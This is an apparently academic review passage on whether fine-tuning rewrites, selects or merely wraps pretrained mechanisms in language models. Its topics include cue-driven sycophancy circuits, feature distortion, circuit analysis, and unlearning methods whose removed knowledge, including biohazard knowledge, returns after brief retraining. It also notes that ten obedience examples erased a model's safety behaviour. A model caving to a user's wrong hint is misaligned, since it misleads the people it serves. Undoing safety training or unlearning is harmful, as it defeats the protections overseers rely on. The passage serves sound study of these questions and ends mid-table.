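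The example from safety training is less convincing. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient agent cut its safety score from 100 per cent to 0, and training it on ten refusals brought the score back to about 99. This recovery doesn't show that the original refusal mechanism survived, because ten refusals might be enough to teach a model to refuse from scratch.

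Zheng and colleagues explain the loss as a decline in "task alignment", the ability to apply knowledge to a particular task. Their mathematical argument uses a simplified network made of linear layers. Let one layer turn its input X into Y = WX, and suppose training adds a change ΔW to the weights such that WᵀΔW = 0. The output then changes by ΔY = ΔWX, and

YᵀΔY = XᵀWᵀΔWX = 0.

The change from fine-tuning is orthogonal to the old output, which remains in the activations alongside the new signal. This explains why the old answers can come back. It doesn't explain as well why they disappear, because a later layer that read only the old directions would give the same result as before.

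The survival of the facts is again compatible with a wrapper, so what matters is where the change took place. Zheng and colleagues found that shifts in the activations began in the bottom layers, nearest the input, and spread upwards. Freezing these layers while the model learned about the new people raised its final accuracy on the original ones from 11 to 44 per cent. This should not have helped much if the forgetting came only from a correction applied to finished answers. But changes in the bottom layers cannot be the whole explanation, because more than half of the accuracy was lost even with those layers frozen, whereas training on the new questions together with a fifth of the old ones kept it at 77 per cent.

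*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) gives a different explanation of the same phenomenon. It describes the internal representations as intact and places the disruption between them and the output layer. This explanation is much closer to the wrapper account, and it is hard to reconcile with shifts that start in the network's bottom layers.

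### Cue-following from the base model to the final model

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, followed a single mechanism through the stages of post-training. They studied prompts that hint at a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is B". They call the hint a cue, and they call abandoning a correct answer for the suggested one caving. The other main cues were a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and an earlier example in which the same question had a wrong label. Researchers usually treat these as separate biases, and a common explanation is that training on human preferences causes them, because people like to be agreed with.

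Gupta and colleagues first looked for a shared mechanism. In models that had caved, they reset the outputs of eight attention heads to their values on the same question without the cue. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, this reversed 69 to 92 per cent of the changed answers in held-out cases, pooled over the four kinds of cue, though in Llama a fifth of those cases had also been used to select the heads. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8 per cent. In the two models tested, resetting heads chosen without data from one kind of cue still reversed 60 to 98 per cent of the changes that cue caused. The mechanism was less concentrated in Qwen-2.5-14B, where resetting the top eight heads reversed only 44 per cent.

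Base models already cave when given the questions as plain text. Comparisons in chat format hide this, because four of the six base models could barely answer in that format and so had few correct answers to abandon. In plain text, on questions that both the base and tuned versions could answer, tuning significantly reduced caving in four of the six models. In Gemma-2-9B, caving fell from 71 to 25 per cent.

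The researchers also copied weights from the base models back into the tuned versions, in six heads that take part in cue-following. They restored the query weights, which help determine which tokens a head attends to, and the output weights, which determine how the head's result enters the residual stream. The tuned models still caved almost as often as before, so tuning had evidently not produced the behaviour by changing these weights.

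Tuning seems to change when the model uses the heads. Gupta and colleagues tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue. In chat format, the model then gave the suggested answer to 86 to 94 per cent of a set of questions on which Meta's tuned version was known to give in to the cue. A model tuned on 939,000 examples did so on 80 per cent. Resetting the eight heads found in Meta's version undid 54 to 73 per cent of the newly changed answers, so the brief tuning had largely caused the model to use the same heads.

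Placing eight ordinary exchanges before the question raised the base model's rate from 22 to 69 per cent without any fine-tuning, so a wrapper learned in fine-tuning cannot explain the increase. The same text without user and assistant markers did not increase the cue's effect.

Gupta and colleagues used one result only as a check, but it bears directly on whether fine-tuning selects an existing mechanism or adds a wrapper. They copied the first 12 layers of a tuned model into the Llama base model and left the later layers unchanged. Caving in chat format rose from 21 to 90 per cent. The six heads used in the weight-copying test all lie above the copied layers, and a wrapper that corrected their output would have to come later still, where the hybrid model had only base weights. The hybrid also answered 72 per cent of the questions correctly without a cue, up from 3 per cent, so the early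 layers may switch on question-answering in chat format generally, with cue-following as a side effect. However, the researchers did not reset the heads in this hybrid, so its caving may partly depend on other components.

#### What reinforcement learning changed

The study's two main series of models, Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, are trained with DPO and then with reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Gupta and colleagues measured how much a cue raised the probability of the wrong option at each stage. This effect grew from DPO to the final stage in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of the increases remained significant after correction for multiple testing. They ranged from 0.9 to 11.6 percentage points. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model, whose weights changed only 1/45 as much in the final stage as those of the 8-billion-parameter version.

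To find the source of the increase, the researchers exchanged attention patterns between the two stages in six middle layers. They recorded where one model's heads directed their attention on a prompt and imposed those patterns on the other model, which otherwise used its own weights. If S is the average effect of the cue, the share of the difference that the exchange moved is

M = (S after the exchange − S before) / (S of the other model − S before).

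An M of 0 means no movement, and an M of 1 means that the model reached the other model's level. For cues that suggested an answer, M was between 0.61 and 0.73 in both series, whichever of the two models received the patterns. Answers to questions without a cue stayed correct. In each series, the absolute value of M stayed below 0.3 for all 20 random sets of six layers chosen to avoid the circuit.

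The six middle layers come just before the first of the heads that attend to the suggested letter. Most of the difference therefore seems to arise in the layers that feed into those heads, as selection predicts. But where the heads attend doesn't explain all of the difference, because in Tulu, exchanging only the content they retrieve moved about a third of it. The researchers had predicted almost none.

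Some of the controls did not work as planned. Gupta and colleagues had required the middle layers to move more than twice as much of the difference as any control set, but in Tulu, random sets that included layer 17 moved 63 to 74 per cent of it, because that layer contains an important head of the circuit. They noticed this afterwards and excluded the layer from a second round of controls. In all, 13 of their preset rules were not met, and the only record of when they set the rules is their own project log. The exchanges used only 57 questions for Tulu and 54 for OLMo.

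The study's largest limitation is its reliance on multiple-choice questions. On open questions, resetting the circuit reversed only 16 per cent of the changed answers in Gemma-2-2B and 7 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, where the best random set reached 5 per cent. The figures were higher when a user challenged a correct answer in a second message, at 75 per cent in Gemma and 44 per cent in Llama. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their heads may overlap with heads that other researchers have linked to choosing the answer letter. If so, the circuit would matter less on open questions, which have no letters to choose. They claim only that post-training does not build this circuit, and leave open whether it changes other parts of the model.

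### Changes that fit both accounts

Whether a change counts as selection can depend on the capability in question. For example, a pretrained model is capable of recognising a prompt's format, and tuning could add a small step that transforms the result so that the model handles a chat prompt like a plain-text question. That step would be a wrapper around the format recogniser, but a change in selection for the heads further up the network that follow cues.

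Gupta and colleagues give an example close to this. They calculated the average difference between a tuned model's activations and the base model's at one early layer, then added it to the base model's activations there. On 120 questions not used in the calculation, the altered base model caved at a rate of 87 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for the tuned model. A random addition of similar size had no such effect. Adding a fixed list of numbers at one layer is almost as simple as adding 1 to a count, so the change looks like a wrapper where it enters the network and like selection at the heads it activates. The addition did not reproduce the whole effect of tuning, because the altered model answered only 40 per cent of the questions correctly without a cue, compared with 79 per cent for the tuned model.

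Activation patching could separate the accounts for a given capability, but only if the old and new tasks require different answers. In the experiments on entity tracking, invented biographies and cues, the required answers stayed the same. For example, the apple was in box F before and after tuning, and the people in the biographies kept the same birthdays. When a mechanism already gives the required answer, a wrapper has nothing to correct. In Jain and colleagues' terms, these capabilities are strongly relevant, and their account predicts that fine-tuning will amplify them. Their clearest wrappers come from counting tasks in which the old answer was wrong for the new question. The evidence for selection and the evidence for wrappers therefore come largely from different kinds of task, and neither shows that the other account fails on the tasks that support it.

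## The case that fine-tuning rewrites or builds mechanisms

The strongest version of the rewriting account does not require a large change to any single weight. A network's output depends on many weights, so small changes that push it in the same direction can add up. Suppose a neuron takes input from 10,000 others, each with an activation of 1. If fine-tuning raises each incoming weight by 0.001, the neuron's total input rises by 10. Training encourages such coordinated changes because the gradient of each weight is proportional to the activation it multiplies. A pretrained network also contains many useful parts, so a few examples might be enough to combine them into a new mechanism.

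The wrapper account claims that the pretrained capability survives fine-tuning and that the new behaviour comes from a small transformation of that capability's output. These claims can fail separately. For example, a model that kept its old mechanism for counting a's but built a new one beside it for counting b's would contradict only the second claim.

### How fine-tuning can distort features

A feature is a quantity that a network computes from its input and makes available to later layers, such as the number of a's in a string. The worry that fine-tuning damages features is older than the wrapper account. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) cite a 2022 finding by Kumar and colleagues that full fine-tuning, which trains every layer at the same rate, can substantially distort pretrained features and harm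 generalisation.

A network with two inputs shows how this can happen. Suppose it computes the feature z = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ and outputs vz. Pretraining has set b₁, b₂ and v to 1, so the network outputs x₁ + x₂. The new task is to output twice that sum, but x₂ is 0 in every tuning example, so the gradient for b₂ is zero and b₂ doesn't change during tuning.

If the developer trains only v, it rises to 2 and the network is right on every input. If the developer trains all the weights, v and b₁ stay equal because they start equal and have equal gradients. Training stops when their product is 2, so each is about 1.41. The network now outputs 2x₁ + 1.41x₂, which is correct on all the tuning examples but wrong whenever x₂ is not 0. The feature has become 1.41x₁ + x₂, and rescaling it cannot recover the old sum.

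Training v alone produced a wrapper, whereas training everything achieved the same error on the tuning data by changing the feature itself.

The same thing happens in larger networks. If a linear layer computes the features Bx, each training example changes B by some column of numbers u multiplied by that example's input, written as a row. After many steps the total change is

ΔB = u₁x₁ᵀ + u₂x₂ᵀ + …

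where x₁, x₂ and so on are now whole training inputs. For an input x at right angles to all of them, ΔBx = 0. The features therefore move only in the directions that the new data excite. On other inputs they keep their old values, which no longer match the new output weights.

Boursier and Flammarion measured this distortion in a small simulated network with one hidden layer and 500 inputs. The network started with 20 of the 21 features the new task required, and they trained it on 4,000 examples. They then refitted the output weights to the old task and measured the remaining error. This amounts to training a linear probe on the hidden layer, so it comes close to testing for a capability as Jain and colleagues define it.

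Full fine-tuning distorted the old features. Training the output weights first and then the whole network is a common precaution, but it only delayed the damage, which ended up about as large. Training the hidden layer much more slowly than the output weights left the features almost intact, as did penalising changes to the hidden weights from their pretrained values. All four methods brought the training error close to zero, so the training error didn't show which networks had kept their old features.

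This result contradicts the claim that capabilities survive, at least for this network under full fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues saw comparable damage in compiled models at high learning rates. But the damage is a matter of degree, because a distorted feature may still carry much of the old information, and simple precautions prevented the damage.

### Learning a feature that pretraining did not supply

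The main result of the same paper is a proof that fine-tuning can build something new. In the setting that Boursier and Flammarion study, an input x consists of d independent, normally distributed numbers, and the correct answer is

y = σ(w₁\*·x) + … + σ(wₘ\*·x) + σ(wₘ₊₁\*·x),

where σ(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each w\* is a direction in the input space, and each term is a feature that responds to inputs along that direction. The network has the same form, with m + 1 neurons whose weights w₁, …, wₘ₊₁ it has to learn, along with an output weight for each neuron. Pretraining has already found the first m directions exactly. The last neuron starts with a random direction and a very small length α, like a unit that pretraining never used.

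The proof assumes that the true directions are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. It also assumes that the output weights adapt infinitely faster than the hidden ones, so they always have the best possible values for the current hidden weights.

These assumptions explain why the old features stay where they are. Under this form of training, each neuron's weights keep their length and change only in direction. For a new neuron of length α to contribute to the answer, its output weight must be on the order of 1/α, which makes the gradient on its hidden weights larger by the same factor. Because the neuron is short, a step of a given size also turns it through an angle about 1/α times as large. Together, these effects make it turn about 1/α² times as fast as a neuron of length 1, or 10,000 times as fast if α is 0.01. As α approaches zero, the new neuron finishes turning before the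 old ones have moved.

It remains to show that the new neuron turns the right way. Let u be its overlap with the missing direction, which is 1 when the two coincide, and let p measure how far it points towards the old directions. Let a be its output weight after rescaling for the neuron's length. As long as p is small,

- u grows at a rate of at least a constant times a(1 − u)
- p grows at a rate of at most a constant times a(1/√m + p)

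The overlap therefore increases towards 1 while the drift towards the old features remains slow. The argument requires that a never reach zero, because the neuron would then stop turning. If a starts positive, it stays positive, because the error never rises during this training and a return to zero would raise it.

The neuron also must not start too close to the old directions. For a random direction in d dimensions, p is about √(m/d), which is below 1/√m when d is larger than m². The theorem therefore requires d to be at least a constant times m².

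Under these conditions, the network very probably recovers the missing feature from a number of examples proportional to d, regardless of how many features it already had. Learning all m + 1 features from scratch would take at least on the order of m times d examples. The simulation described above used random directions that were not exactly at right angles, and slow training of the hidden layer still worked well. It used 4,000 examples, far fewer than the network's 10,500 hidden weights.

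No wrapper could have produced the new feature. The missing direction is at right angles to the old ones, so for normally distributed inputs the old features carry no information about it, and no function of them could recover it. In the simulation, training only the output weights left an error that more training could not remove.

The theorem also shows that a network can build a mechanism while keeping its old features, so it contradicts only the claim about the transformation. The proof applies to a two-layer network with a special training schedule, and gives little evidence of how often this happens in a language model.

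### What sparse autoencoders detect

In a language model, the individual neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to unrelated things. One explanation is that the model represents more features than it has neurons, using overlapping directions in its activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to separate these directions. It converts an activation x into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds x by adding up directions from a learned dictionary, weighted by the entries of z. Training minimises

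‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …),

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation and λ sets how strongly the training favours short descriptions. Researchers can often describe in words what makes a given entry active, such as programming syntax or polite greetings.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used autoencoders that Google had trained on Gemma 3 1B, a small language model. The largest autoencoder had a dictionary of 262,144 directions for representing activations of 1,152 numbers each. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies of the model on logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools, then ran activations from before and after fine-tuning through the same fixed autoencoders. The starting model had already been trained to follow instructions, so the experiment measures the effects of further fine-tuning.

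The table gives the cosine similarity between the activations before and after tuning, and between the corresponding sparse lists. A value of 1 means two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

| Tuning task | Activations, layer 7 | Sparse features, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Sparse features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
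| Refusals | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calls | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the apparent stability of the activations hides substantial changes in meaning. But the activations themselves are less stable than they appear, because two activations of equal length with a similarity of 0.96 differ by 28 per cent of that length.

The autoencoder can also magnify small changes. It sets an entry to zero if its value falls below a learned threshold, so with a threshold of 1, a rise from 0.98 to 1.02 changes the entry from 0 to 1.02. Random changes of the same size might therefore lower the sparse similarity too, but Chopra does not report that comparison.

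A more basic objection is that an autoencoder fitted to the original model may describe the tuned model's activations incorrectly. Chopra replies that the autoencoder stayed fixed, so any change in its output must reflect a real change in the model. That is true, but the autoencoder could still misrepresent the change. If tuning adds a new direction, the autoencoder has no feature for it and has to express it as a mixture of old ones, which could look like the disruption of many unrelated features. One way to check is to test whether the autoencoder reconstructs the tuned model's activations as accurately as the original's. Chopra reports no such test, and cites earlier work on how fragile reconstruction is after fine-tuning, which strengthens the objection.

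The same caution applies to the finding about code. Chopra identified the main directions in which tuning had moved the activations, shifted the original model's activations slightly along the most disruptive of these directions, and noted which features switched on or off. Code-related features made up 40 per cent of the switched features at layer 22 for logical inference and 25 per cent for mathematics, although neither task involves programming.

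These percentages are 4 features out of 10 and 5 out of 20, because the analysis kept only the ten most frequently switched features for each direction. A language model sorted them into categories using automatically generated descriptions. Without knowing how common code features are in the whole dictionary, we can't tell whether tuning affected them more than others. Chopra also didn't test whether the tuned models had become worse at programming. The study therefore shows that the activations changed, but its results are consistent with the old capabilities surviving and with fine-tuning adding only a wrapper.

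### Changes in the connections of a circuit

Other researchers have compared circuits before and after fine-tuning. A circuit's nodes are components such as attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each block that process each position separately. Its edges are the paths through which one component's output affects another. The studies below map the circuit for the fine-tuning task. They can suggest that the mechanism for that task is new, but they do not test whether a different, older capability has survived.

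In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier work found little rebuilding of mechanisms because it used tasks the models could already do, or tuned them on general data. They therefore chose five kinds of mathematical problem that their models did badly on. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, for example, tuning with low-rank adapters raised accuracy from 18 to about 80 per cent.

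To find each circuit, they estimated how much the loss would change if an edge carried the signal from an altered prompt, such as one with a minus sign in place of a plus. They kept the highest-scoring 5 per cent of edges and repeated the search at successive points in training. They divided the number of edges that entered or left the circuit at each stage by the number in the initial circuit, and averaged the results. They did the same for nodes. In the three tasks they compared, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. Most of the edge changes were in the middle layers, and the layers nearest the input hardly changed.

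This suggests that tuning connects existing components in new ways, but some of the difference between edges and nodes comes from how the researchers count them. A node leaves the circuit only when it loses all its edges. If a node has three edges and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of dropping out, the node has only a 0.8 per cent chance of dropping out. Edges would therefore change more than nodes even if the changes were random.

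A second experiment gives better evidence that the changes matter. Wang and colleagues gave larger adapters to the five layers with the most edge changes and reached 82.7 per cent on the same addition and subtraction task. They reached 77.5 per cent when they chose the five layers at random and trained the same number of parameters.

These results do not necessarily conflict with Prakash and colleagues' finding that the old entity-tracking circuit survived fine-tuning. Llama-7B could already do that task two-thirds of the time, whereas the circuits that Wang and colleagues found before tuning reproduced mostly wrong answers. Those wrong answers do not prove that the base model lacked a working arithmetic mechanism for tuning to wrap or select. But if it did lack one, tuning may have assembled one from existing parts.

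Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, found changes even in tasks that a model already did well. They followed circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and measured the distance between an earlier and a later circuit as

D = Σ |I_before(e) − I_after(e)|,

where I(e) is the effect on the output of patching edge e, and the sum covers all edges. Attention components changed much more than MLPs. The circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" shifted considerably although the model's accuracy on the task had started above 85 per cent.

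However, D also rises if tuning merely strengthens an existing circuit, because every I(e) then grows. A large distance is therefore compatible with selection. Some of the apparent movement in attention may also come from the choice of examples. When Chen and colleagues mapped the same model twice using different samples of the data, the rank correlation between the edge effects in the two maps was 0.85 for MLPs but only 0.66 for attention on a task that requires repeating an earlier pattern.

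### Predicting the circuit before tuning

If fine-tuning only used an existing circuit, a circuit map made before tuning should show which components will matter afterwards. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) compared such maps with the circuits of fully tuned models. Across four language tasks, only 18 to 26 per cent of the 50 most important units were the same before and after tuning.

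They then tried to predict the later circuit. They tuned the model very briefly, on 1 per cent of the data at 1 per cent of the usual learning rate, and recorded the change in the weights, Δ. If E(θ) is the estimated effect of a component when the model has weights θ, and S(θ) is the gradient of E, then its effect after a change K times as large is approximately

E(θ + KΔ) ≈ E(θ) + ½[S(θ) + S(θ + KΔ)]·KΔ.

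This multiplies the average of the slopes at the two ends by the distance. The resulting ranking shared 28 to 36 per cent of its top 50 with the tuned model. But the researchers chose the range of K for each task by checking which values best matched the tuned model, so the prediction was not completely blind.

The low overlap may also exaggerate how much changed. The paper does not report the overlap between two separately tuned copies of the same model, which might be low too. Ten components accounted for nearly 90 per cent of the estimated effect of the top 1,000, so most of the top 50 have little influence. An overlap of 20 per cent, or ten components, could therefore include all the important ones.

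Two further results suggest that fine-tuning had changed more than minor components. Circuits chosen from the predicted rankings reproduced the tuned circuit's output more closely than those chosen from the original model. Training only the highest-ranked 20 per cent of weights gave 56 per cent accuracy on arithmetic when the ranking came from the original model and 99 per cent when it came from the prediction. Training a random 20 per cent gave 44 per cent.

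The original circuit was a poor guide to which weights needed training. But the weights that need training don't always do most of the computation. In the two-input network, changing v was enough to learn the new task, although b₁ and b₂ still computed the sum. The weights that Chen and colleagues predicted could therefore belong to a new mechanism or to a wrapper around an old one.

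## Is a capability that no longer shows still stored?

Developers who tune an a-counting model to count b's may not care whether the a-counter remains. Unlearning is a harder test for the wrapper account because it is meant to remove something the model knows. If the wrapper or selection account is right, the knowledge should still be in the weights afterward.

Unlearning methods usually work with two collections of text: a forget set, which contains the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which represents what the model should keep. Gradient difference, one of the simplest methods, minimises

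−L(forget set) + αL(retain set),

where L is the usual loss. The minus sign makes the model worse at predicting the forget set, and α sets how strongly training protects everything else. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on activations instead. When the model reads text from the forget set, RMU pushes the activations in some layers towards a random direction, while keeping the activations on other text close to their old values.

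Neither method checks whether the knowledge has left the weights. Both reach their targets once the knowledge stops affecting the output or the chosen activations, and hiding the knowledge is enough to do that.

### Testing facts that retraining does not reveal

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, made early use of the design that Zheng and colleagues later applied to invented biographies, in which researchers retrain a model on some facts and test it on others. Deeb and Roger begin with a definition of deletion. The World Health Organization dates from 1948, but suppose it dated from 1949 and the training data said so. If unlearning has deleted the fact, the final weights should look the same in both cases, apart from random variation in training. In symbols,

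I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the answer, θ stands for the trained weights and U is the unlearning process. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition is strict. A model that gives 1948 an unusually low probability hasn't deleted the fact, because the answer it avoids is the right one.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They randomly split the facts targeted for unlearning into two groups, T and V, retrain the model on T and test it on V. They choose facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of different historical events. Retraining on T therefore can't teach the model the facts in V, though it may undo a general tendency to withhold such facts. If accuracy on V is well above chance, the knowledge must already have been in the weights.

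Their main experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 multiple-choice questions for retraining and 157 for testing. After retraining the unlearned and original models in the same way, they divided the unlearned model's accuracy on V by the original model's. For facts from pretraining, the ratio was at least 88 per cent for gradient difference, RMU and a third method that trained the model on wrong answers, in settings where unlearning reduced accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5 per cent. Even when stronger unlearning with RMU had reduced accuracy on the retain set to 25 per cent, retraining still brought back much of the model's knowledge of dates.

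The ratio slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing among four answers gives a score of 25 per cent. For example, if the original model scored 80 per cent and the unlearned one 70.4, the ratio would be 88 per cent, but the unlearned model would have recovered only about 83 per cent of the original's advantage over guessing.

The results were different for facts the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on randomly generated birthdays and then tried to remove them. The ratio stayed high for RMU but was below 35 per cent for the other two methods. The original model can't score more than 100 per cent, so these two models must have answered fewer than 35 per cent of the held-out questions correctly. A control model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2 per cent after the same retraining, with a margin of error of up to 5.5 percentage points.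 The two methods had therefore left little or nothing that this test could detect.

The unlearning methods may have deleted the birthdays, or hidden each one separately so that retraining on some did not expose the others. To check whether their test could detect such hiding, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew the facts were still present. They taught it the birthdays with the later half of its layers frozen, then froze the earlier half and trained the later half to forget some people's birthdays but keep others'. Accuracy on the birthdays it was trained to forget fell to 35 per cent, and retraining raised it to 83 per cent. This makes deletion a more plausible explanation of the first result, although the example is artificial. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, as Jain and colleagues claim. If so, tests of unlearning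 that use newly taught facts will make the methods look better than they are.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly found the same weakness. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) applied five unlearning methods to Llama 3.2 3B until the model got no questions about the forgotten material right. Retraining on a small part of that material raised accuracy above 60 per cent in the worst case. More tellingly, training on 1,000 examples from a general instruction dataset brought the knowledge back in most of the models. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) examines recovery after training on harmless data that exclude the target facts, and identifies syntax as the hidden driver in its subtitle. If sentences of a familiar form are enough to bring back facts they don't contain, unlearning has probably blocked a way of answering, much as the selection account would predict.

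Facts can also reappear without any retraining. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned a set of facts in English, Chinese and Russian. Unlearning them in English cut its English score from 97 to 4, but its Chinese score fell by only 9 points and its Russian score by only 4 points. The facts appear to have stayed in the model, blocked only for questions in English. But the model had scored only 19 in German before any unlearning, so what it learned in three languages had barely carried over to a fourth. It may have stored a separate copy of the facts for each language, in which case unlearning could have deleted the English copy.

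### Models that never had the knowledge

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the held-out-fact test doesn't suit skills such as writing code, because practice on some examples helps with the rest. They also chose not to count the steps needed to relearn something, because they lacked a reliable baseline. A control model that never had the knowledge can provide one, but this requires pretraining another model.

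In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological hazards. Their filter first flagged documents containing terms from a list. The stricter version discarded every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. In the other version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the hazardous topics but did about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests.

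O'Brien and colleagues compared models trained on filtered data with unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that is meant to scramble a model's activations on hazardous text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of retraining on relevant text, far more than the models with post-training protection. That is still less than a thousandth of the models' original training.

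Retraining on general encyclopaedia articles was more informative than the difference in speed. It quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. Both kinds of model were trained on the same articles, so the articles alone cannot explain the recovered answers. The circuit-broken models must have kept much or all of their knowledge of hazardous biology from pretraining.

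The filtered models lacked this knowledge, but they could still understand a biology text: when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, they could find and use it. O'Brien and colleagues also point to studies in which filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models safer. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but less well for general tendencies such as rudeness, which need no special knowledge.

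But a filtered model isn't a perfect control. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much training data rather than too little, so their filtered models probably missed some ordinary biology as well. That would slow the filtered models' relearning and make the protected models appear to have kept more than they did.

The choice of control can make a large difference. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares a 1.8-billion-parameter model unlearned with RMU to three controls of the same size. To regain the unwanted ability, the RMU model needed a thirteenth as many tokens as a control trained without the relevant individual tokens, a third as many as a control that saw those tokens but was not trained to predict them, and two-thirds as many as a control trained without whole documents. The same unlearned model can therefore seem to have kept nearly everything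 or rather little, depending on the control. The third control may have learned some of the relevant material, because filtering whole documents may leave relevant passages in those that remain. The unlearned model recovered faster in all three comparisons, and the gap widened with model size.

### What the speed of recovery proves

One control model also can't show how much relearning times vary by chance. Image classifiers take little compute to train, so Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, could train ten controls on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, leaving out one of its ten classes. They also trained classifiers on all ten classes and used several methods to make them forget one. They then retrained the models on five images of the missing class and counted the epochs, or passes through the training data, each model needed to recognise at least 90 per cent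 of new images of that class.

| Model | Runs that relearned the class | Epochs needed | Accuracy on the other classes at that point (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the class | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58 |
| Unlearned with SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83 |
| Unlearned with POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78 |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0 |
| Unlearned with Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | Not reached | Not applicable |

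Relearning a class from five images in 25 epochs is not clear proof of hidden knowledge, because most of the networks that had never seen the class also learned it from five images. Networks treated with SSD recovered only 1.3 to 1.9 times as fast as these controls, but the ranges do not overlap, so SSD probably left something useful behind.

SCRUB's recovery is the fastest but the least meaningful, because a network that gets every image of the other classes wrong could reach 90 per cent accuracy on the missing class by assigning every image to it.

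Amnesiac shows the opposite problem. Its network failed to relearn a class that most of the controls learned, so missing knowledge alone can't explain the failure. Yong and colleagues compared the networks' internal representations of the missing class on a scale where 1 means the same structure. The controls averaged about 0.80 against one another, but the Amnesiac network scored 0.09 against them. Unlearning had apparently left it in an unusual state that was hard to train. A method can therefore delay relearning without making the model resemble one that never had the knowledge.

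Probes need the same kind of control. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) includes vision models trained on ordinary photographs and then retrained without certain classes. Simple readouts of their activations could apparently still identify the missing classes with high accuracy, presumably because features learned from other images were enough to tell them apart. This is awkward for Jain and colleagues' definition of a capability by linear readout, because it implies that a model can have the capability to recognise a class it was never trained to name.

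### Copying a suppressed model into a fresh network

A comparison of models with nearly identical behaviour but different training histories avoids some of these difficulties. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small language model on English and Korean and a control on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same probabilities as the control on text in both languages, by minimising

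D = Σ p(t) log[p(t)/q(t)],

where p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the control and the bilingual model give to a possible next token t. D is zero only when the two models make identical predictions. Training a model on another's outputs in this way is known as distillation. Lee and colleagues also trained a network with random starting weights to match the control.

D fell almost to zero for both models, so all three now handled Korean text in nearly the same way. But when the researchers trained all three on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the control, while the fresh network learned it about as fast as the control. The same thing happened with models that had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

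Since the outputs matched, the difference must have come from the weights. Unlearning methods generally aim to make a model behave as if it had never seen the unwanted data. The model in this experiment did so almost perfectly, yet it still had an advantage in relearning. As in other retraining tests, that advantage could come from surviving parts of the Korean mechanism, such as features for script and grammar.

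A simple calculation suggests why the old network keeps the hidden part and a fresh one doesn't acquire it. Suppose an output is

y = ve + wk,

where e is a feature for English, k is a feature for Korean, and v and w are weights. Suppression sets w to 0. If b is an earlier weight that helps to compute k, the gradient for b is

(∂L/∂y) × w × (∂k/∂b) = 0.

While w stays at 0, further training on the output doesn't change b, so the network keeps k without using it. A fresh network starts without k, and training it to copy y does nothing to build k, because y no longer depends on k. In real networks, suppressed features usually still have some influence on the output.

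Lee and colleagues applied three standard unlearning methods to their models and then distilled each result into a fresh network. Distillation always slowed relearning, in some cases to nearly the speed of a model trained on filtered data. It was least effective for RMU on arithmetic. Before distillation, the RMU model still solved 6.8 per cent of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3 per cent for a method that trains the model to be as uncertain as possible on the forget set. The quality of the unlearning matters, perhaps because the fresh network learns part of the unwanted skill from the problems the original model can still solve.

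### Deletion after pretraining

Distillation into a fresh network discards the old weights, so it does not show that further training can delete knowledge from them. Training can destroy knowledge if it goes far enough. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) put the language model Yi-6B through 100 unlearning requests in a row. They used gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set without protecting anything else, and then retrained the model on the forgotten data. The table gives the model's accuracy at two learning rates, one six times the other.

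| Learning rate | Data | Original (%) | After unlearning (%) | After retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
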